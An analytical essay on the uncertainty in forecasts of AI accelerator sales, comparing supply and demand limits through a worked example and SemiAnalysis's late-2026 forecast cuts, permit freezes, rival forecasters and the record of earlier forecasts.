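A second foundry would also need EUV machines. If lithography becomes the main limit at the end of the decade, Samsung or Intel could expand only by buying machines that would otherwise have gone to TSMC, and the total number of chips would hardly change. ASML would then face the same choice TSMC faces now. It announced in July that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, and it has to decide how much more to add before it knows how many fabs its customers will build.

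## How far demand drives the error in chip forecasts

ASML, TSMC and the cloud companies plan around forecasts of chip sales, and those forecasts can be wrong about supply, demand or price. Demand has by far the widest range of the three, but it may not cause the most error. Sales can't exceed supply, so much of that range may have no effect on the number of chips sold.

### A two-year example

Suppose the number of tokens that a year's output of chips can produce grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the world's capacity with a fixed model. In two years, supply will be 11.6 times today's (3.4 × 3.4). Forecasters know this to within a factor of 1.3 either way, so it will be between about 9 and 15 times today's. Demand at today's price could be anywhere from 4 to 100 times its current level.

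On a logarithmic scale, the demand range is about six times as wide as the supply range:

- width of the supply range = log (15.1 ÷ 8.9) = 0.23
- width of the demand range = log (100 ÷ 4) = 1.40

If the price stays the same and supply turns out to be 11.6x, sales grow 11.6-fold whether demand is 12x or 100x. Demand affects sales only between 4x and 11.6x, which is a third of its range on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about demand can therefore change sales by a factof 2.9 (11.6 ÷ 4), while uncertainty about supply can change them by a factor of 1.7. Demand is the larger source of error, but its effect is only about twice as wide as supply's on the logarithmic scale, and it can only lower sales relative to the supply forecast.

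The position of the demand range matters as much as its width. If supply matched the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, it would reach 6.3x in two years instead of 11.6x, and the chance that demand falls short of supply would drop from 33% to 14%. If supply still reached 11.6x but demand were between 2x and 50x, also a 25-fold range, that chance would be 55%.

Assuming that forecasters can predict supply to within a factor of 1.3 is also rather optimistic. They may be able to do so for wafers, but probably not for tokens. Estimates of growth in token capacity range from 2.6x to 4.6x a year, or 6.8x to 21x over two years. The highest two-year estimate is 3.1 times the lowest, a gap slightly larger than the effect of demand.

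So far the example has kept the price fixed. If the price moves until demand equals supply, and the price elasticity is 1, the results are:

| Demand at today's price | Sales if the price stays fixed | Price that matches demand to a supply of 11.6x | Spending at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4x | 0.34x | 4x |
| 11.6x | 11.6x | 1x | 11.6x |
| 30x | 11.6x | 2.6x | 30x |
| 100x | 11.6x | 8.6x | 100x |

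Above 11.6x, more demand raises prices and leaves the number of chips unchanged. A forecast of spending therefore depends on demand across the whole range from 4x to 100x, while a forecast of chips depends on it only up to 11.6x.

When demand falls short, chipmakers can cut prices instead of making fewer chips. Nvidia could cut its prices a lot, since a B200 at 34% of today's price would still sell for about twice what it costs to make. But Nvidia might prefer to make fewer chips to protect its price, and cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of the buildings and electricity needed to run them. A shortfall in demand would probably reduce both prices and volumes, in proportions that are hard to predict.

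### The forecast cuts of November 2026

SemiAnalysis made cuts of both kinds on 13 November 2026, when it revised its forecast of accelerator sales only 11 days after the previous version. The newsletter 456X Semi-AI gives the fullest account. The old totals for 2028 and 2030 come from two reports on a Chinese news site, 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元* and 钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, and those for 2027 and 2029 follow from the percentage cuts:

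| Year | Old forecast of spending | New forecast of spending | Cut | Growth in the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | $392 billion | about 0% | – |
| 2027 | $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1,040 billion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave three causes and said the first two mattered more. The first was slower growth in AI developers' revenue during the third quarter. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of their revenue from tokens, and then its forecast of how much compute they would add, so that the revenue could realistically pay for the compute.

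The second cause was tighter finance. Lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, especially about projects without a hyperscaler as a committed customer. With less money, data-centre developers secured land and power and put up buildings more slowly, which left fewer places to install chips. SemiAnalysis was still more optimistic about AI developers' revenue than most investors, but it recognised that investors choose which projects to fund based on their own expectations. Its forecast of chip sales therefore depends partly on what investors believe about demand.

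The third was a delay, after the midterm elections, to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres that had been due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

A rough calculation supports this ranking. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2028 imply about $15 billion of accelerators per gigawatt, so the 5.8 gigawatts of delayed capacity would hold about $87 billion of them. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 fell by a combined $430 billion or so. The delay explains at most about a fifth of that, and less if some of the sites still open before the end of 2028.

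### Fewer chips or cheaper chips

Much of the cut in spending came from lower prices. SemiAnalysis also forecasts silicon area, the total area of the logic dies in accelerators, which is close to what TSMC sells. Its forecast of silicon area for 2030 fell by only 15%:

- change in spending = change in silicon area × change in spending per unit of area
- 0.60 = 0.85 × 0.71

Spending per unit of area therefore fell by 29%, which accounts for about two thirds of the 2030 cut on a logarithmic scale. 456X Semi-AI attributes the lower prices to cheaper HBM and lower profit margins at Nvidia.

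The new forecast also has prices falling steeply in 2028 and 2029. Silicon area grows 80% and then 57%, while spending grows 21% and then 5%, so spending per unit of area falls by a third each year.

Part of this fall may come from a change in whose chips companies buy. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 66%, much more than the 40% cut in total spending. As the cloud companies' cheaper in-house chips take a larger share, the average price falls even if no seller cuts its prices. Broadcom is a clearer case of falling prices, because SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the company's 2026–2030 revenue from custom AI chips by 11% without changing the forecast number of chips.

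Lower volume accounted for more of the 2028 cut. Forecast HBM demand for that year fell 30%, slightly more than forecast spending. The HBM demand forecast for 2030 fell only 12%, so SemiAnalysis seems to expect companies to postpone many of their purchases rather than abandon them.

Forecasts in gigawatts also depend on how much power each chip draws. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of power demand from AI chips and servers by about a third, but 60% of the 2030 reduction came from expecting future chips to draw less power than it had previously assumed. A power company could mistake that cut for a collapse in demand for AI.

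### The second cut, in December

SemiAnalysis lowered its 2028 forecast again in December. 金融界 reports that it cut its forecast for new AI capacity outside China by 25%, from 50.5 to 38 gigawatts, and for spending on accelerators by 22%, from $758 billion to $590 billion. Forecast spending per gigawatt rose slightly, from $15.0 billion to $15.5 billion, so the cut in spending came from volume, not price.

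The reductions by buyer were:

| Buyer | Cut in 2028 capacity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 GW |
| Meta | 2 GW |
| Google, direct purchases | about 1 GW |
| Neoclouds and others | 3.5 GW |

Almost half of the total cut comes from OpenAI, because SemiAnalysis doubts that OpenAI will have the money. An error about that one company could change the world forecast by several gigawatts. The OpenAI cut covers 2 gigawatts of Nvidia GPUs, 1 of TPUs, 1 of Trainiums and 2 of chips designed for OpenAI, so it affects almost every major supplier. SemiAnalysis also thinks Meta may reduce its 2028 capital expenditure by close to 40%. It warned of further cuts to its 2029 and 2030 forecasts if AI developers' revenue growth doesn't speed up again.

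金融界 gives SemiAnalysis's December forecast for 2027 as $726 billion, compared with $627 billion in November, and doesn't explain the difference. SemiAnalysis may have raised its forecast because companies are buying earlier or paying more, or it may now include spending that it left out before. The difference may also be a typo, since the two numbers contain the same digits in a different order. The article describes $590 billion as about 19% below the 2027 figure, which is correct for $726 billion, but this doesn't rule out a typo because the percentage may have been calculated from the wrong number.

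Spending would fall 19% in 2028 if the starting figure is $726 billion, but only 6% if it is $627 billion. Either way, SemiAnalysis went in less than six weeks from predicting 37% growth in 2028 to predicting a fall.

SemiAnalysis's view had also changed a lot over the year. In March, Chiam and colleagues believed that with more compute, Anthropic would have added even more than $6 billion of annual revenue in February. In an interview described in 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, Patel predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic alone would need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030 and that the shortage would continue. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in *How to Price a GPU Loan* that most investors still expected Nvidia to sell far fewer chips in the second half of 2026 than SemiAnalysis did.

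Over these months, SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much AI developers will earn and borrow changed much more than the factories due to supply chips in 2028 did. This is good evidence that demand, including the ability to pay, is the main source of uncertainty about 2028. It doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, but $1,040 billion and $590 billion can't both be close to the truth.

### Permits and power

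Regulation could still have a larger effect in 2028 than the 5.8-gigawatt delay suggests. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the elections, gave SemiAnalysis's forecasts for American data centres. It described 2027 as "largely locked in" because builders had already started about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the 20 largest states. But they had not started most of the 62.2 gigawatts forecast for 2028.

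The largest risk was in Texas, which accounts for almost 30% of the 2028 total. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits to data centres on 21 September, including permits for on-site power plants. Governor Greg Abbott could lift the freeze after reviews of the grid and water use. His Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, wanted to keep it until the state passed new rules. Barkin and colleagues estimated that this would take five to nine months longer. Lee (2026) reports in *US voters' backlash against data centers tests AI growth and Musk's empire* that Democrats won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio and in both chambers of Congress, which made a long freeze more likely.

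If Texas planned to open its roughly 18 gigawatts evenly over 2028 and every site opened nine months late, about 14 gigawatts would move into 2029. That is slightly more than the 12.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis removed in December because of weak revenue, although the two forecasts don't measure capacity in quite the same way. The real delay should be much smaller, because some sites already have their permits and others have time to spare.

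Developers had planned a total of about 30 gigawatts for 2028 in the states where a candidate wanted a pause. Barkin and colleagues estimated that only 5.7 gigawatts would be at risk if the less restrictive candidates won. They worried less about states that set conditions, such as studies of water use or payments for grid upgrades, because developers can meet those conditions and keep building.

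These delays don't simply add to the cuts caused by weak demand. If chip buyers want only 38 gigawatts in 2028, losing building sites that nobody would have filled doesn't affect chip sales. Permits matter most if demand recovers and companies have nowhere to put the chips.

Data centre forecasts also become much less reliable beyond sites already under construction. Developers have asked to connect more than a terawatt of large projects to the American grid, but SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority highly speculative. Many have no financing and haven't ordered equipment.

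### Forecasters who disagree

Several other forecasters still expect supply to be the problem. In a June report described in ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies estimated that companies wanted 21.1 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 but only 8.9 gigawatts was operational. Jefferies blamed the supply chain, not demand, and expected the shortage to last for years. If demand really was 2.4 times supply, it could have fallen by more than half without reducing sales. But requests for data-centre space, like chip orders, can include duplicates and speculative projects.

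The market research firm IDC also thinks AI faces a shortage and is not in a bubble, a view Koetsier (2026) presented on 4 December in *IDC*. In April, IDC (2026) had projected that AI infrastructure spending would be $442 billion in 2026 and $877 billion in 2029. In July, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) raised these projections to $497 billion and $1.08 trillion.

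IDC's numbers are closer to SemiAnalysis's than the talk of a shortage suggests:

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2030 | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, early November | Accelerators | $392 billion | $1,531 billion | 3.9x |
| SemiAnalysis, 13 November | Accelerators | $392 billion | $923 billion | 2.4x |
| IDC, July | AI servers and storage | $497 billion | $1,210 billion | 2.4x |

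After SemiAnalysis cut its forecast, it expected the same spending growth as IDC, although IDC expected a shortage and SemiAnalysis expected weak revenue. If chipmakers increased production, IDC would expect buyers to take the extra chips, while SemiAnalysis would expect prices to fall.

Investment banks were more optimistic. On 12 November, the research firm Bernstein put the average forecast of capital expenditure in 2028 at about $1.6 trillion, according to 456X Semi-AI. This isn't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's $758 billion, which covers only accelerators. Bernstein's own accelerator forecasts also predated the elections. It said it had not yet seen any change in demand for chips, so it had little reason to lower its forecasts.

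Suppliers still expected strong sales in 2027. SemiAnalysis's November forecast of 60% growth isn't far below the 70% that Nvidia expected in August. If the December figure of $726 billion is right, growth would be 85%. Forecasts for 2027 therefore differ much less than those for 2028, for which SemiAnalysis alone has predicted both rapid growth and a decline.

Gartner, another research firm, is more pessimistic about whether AI revenue will cover the cost of data centres. It estimates that owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, the cost of finance and a normal return, but expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating as independent companies.

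If Gartner is right, companies will cancel part of the spending they have announced, and chip sales will fall below what factories could supply. But Gartner's revenue forecast is also uncertain. Revenue 2.4 times as high as it forecasts would close the gap, and earlier forecasts of AI markets have been wrong by more than that.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, compared forecasts from those years with later figures. He distinguishes outcomes from newer forecasts, since only an outcome can prove an old forecast wrong:

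| Forecast | Made in | Original figure | Later figure | Kind of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing chips in 2027 | June 2023 | $125 billion | $720–770 billion | New forecast |
| Advanced packaging in 2025, wafers a month | August 2023 | 25,000–30,000 | over 80,000 | New forecast |
| Memory sales in 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | Outcome |
| All chip sales in 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | Outcome |
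| All chip sales in 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | Outcome |
| Data-centre capex in 2027 | May 2024 | $500 billion | $1,180 billion | New forecast |

The first row shows a range because Bajarin's article gives his own 2027 forecast as $720 billion in one place and $770 billion in another. The last row probably understates the change, because the new figure covers only seven companies and the old one covered the whole world.

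The 2023 forecast of $125 billion for AI chips in 2027 was almost certainly far too low. It assumed growth of about 31% a year from $43 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, although that includes networking equipment. According to IDC, spending on AI infrastructure doubled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching $318 billion.

Bajarin thinks forecasters were mainly wrong about demand. They counted the models companies were likely to train and worked out how many accelerators that would take. One estimate from March 2023 assumed 40 to 60 large training projects, which would add $10–15 billion in GPU sales. This left out most of the demand for inference, especially for agents.

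The packaging forecast is particularly useful because it was about supply. It covered about two years, like the example above, but capacity turned out to be about three times the forecast, far outside a factor of 1.3. The January 2025 estimate in the table was itself a forecast for the end of that year, but TSMC must have known most of its plans by then. The forecaster underestimated supply because demand for AI chips rose much faster than expected and TSMC could add packaging lines fairly quickly.

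The 2023 forecaster saw little chance that packaging would remain a bottleneck after 2024, but in July 2026 TSMC said packaging was still limiting its customers' growth, even with three times the expected capacity. Demand for packaging must therefore have been more than three times what the forecaster expected. The two-year example misses this kind of error because it treats supply and demand as independent.

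Prices also caused large errors. Bajarin admits his firm modelled the volume of chips carefully but didn't anticipate how much sellers could charge during a shortage. He now expects the number of chips of all kinds to rise by only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price nearly triples. On a logarithmic scale, about four fifths of the growth in revenue would come from prices. SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to become much cheaper per unit of silicon in 2028. The two forecasts cover different groups of chips, but both show how much a dollar forecast depends on assumptions about price.

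Forecasts of how many companies would use AI, by contrast, were too high. In one survey, technology executives expected almost every company to be using AI in production by the end of 2024. Later surveys found that 30% of companies were doing so in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Forecasters also underestimated how much compute each company would use. The two errors partly offset each other in forecasts of total demand, but the error in compute per company was much larger.

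Forecasts of the whole chip industry were much more accurate, coming within 2% for 2024 and 11% for 2025. AI chips were a smaller part of that total, and weak sales of other chips could hide an error in forecasting them. A forecaster's good record on total chip sales is therefore weak evidence that they will predict accelerator sales well.

Bajarin chose which forecasts to review and doesn't say who made most of them, so readers can't check whether he left out the more accurate ones. The forecasts also all come from one boom, when underestimating demand was the most likely mistake. Cisco's experience in 2001 shows that forecasters can overestimate demand when a boom ends, and SemiAnalysis's latest cuts suggest that some now fear doing so.

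### Which limit matters when

The main source of error depends on the year and on what the forecast measures:

| Quantity | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold | Wafers and memory | Demand and finance | Demand expected when companies approve new fabs |
| Accelerators in use | Buildings and power | Demand, then permits | Demand and power |
| Spending on accelerators | Price and supply | Demand | Price, which depends mainly on demand |

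Forecasters should start from supply when estimating how many accelerators will be sold in 2027, because most suppliers still have more orders than they can fill. Demand also matters, since SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2027 spending by 19%, but sales can't exceed the forecast by much even if demand turns out to be higher.

The number of accelerators running in 2027 is harder to forecast because estimates of new data-centre capacity differ by a factor of two. Better information about demand for tokens would do little to improve the forecast.

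In 2028, demand becomes the largest source of error in forecasts of both chips and spending. New memory and 3-nanometre fabs should be open by then, so a shortage is less likely to hide a fall in demand. Builders haven't started most of the data centres due that year, so companies also have time to cancel them. A long freeze on permits in Texas could affect the number of accelerators in use as much as demand does, but only if demand is strong enough that the missing sites would have been filled.

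By 2030, the error in spending forecasts could be much larger than the error in chip forecasts. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2030 spending by 40% but its forecast of silicon area by only 15%, because it expected prices to absorb most of the fall in demand. That expectation is reasonable for fabs that companies have already paid for, since those companies would rather sell chips cheaply than leave the machines idle.

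That assumption is less safe for fabs that TSMC has yet to approve. If low prices persuade TSMC to build fewer of them, silicon area in 2030 and afterwards could fall by much more than 15%. If demand then recovered, there would be a new shortage, because a fab that TSMC cancels in 2027 can't supply wafers in 2031.
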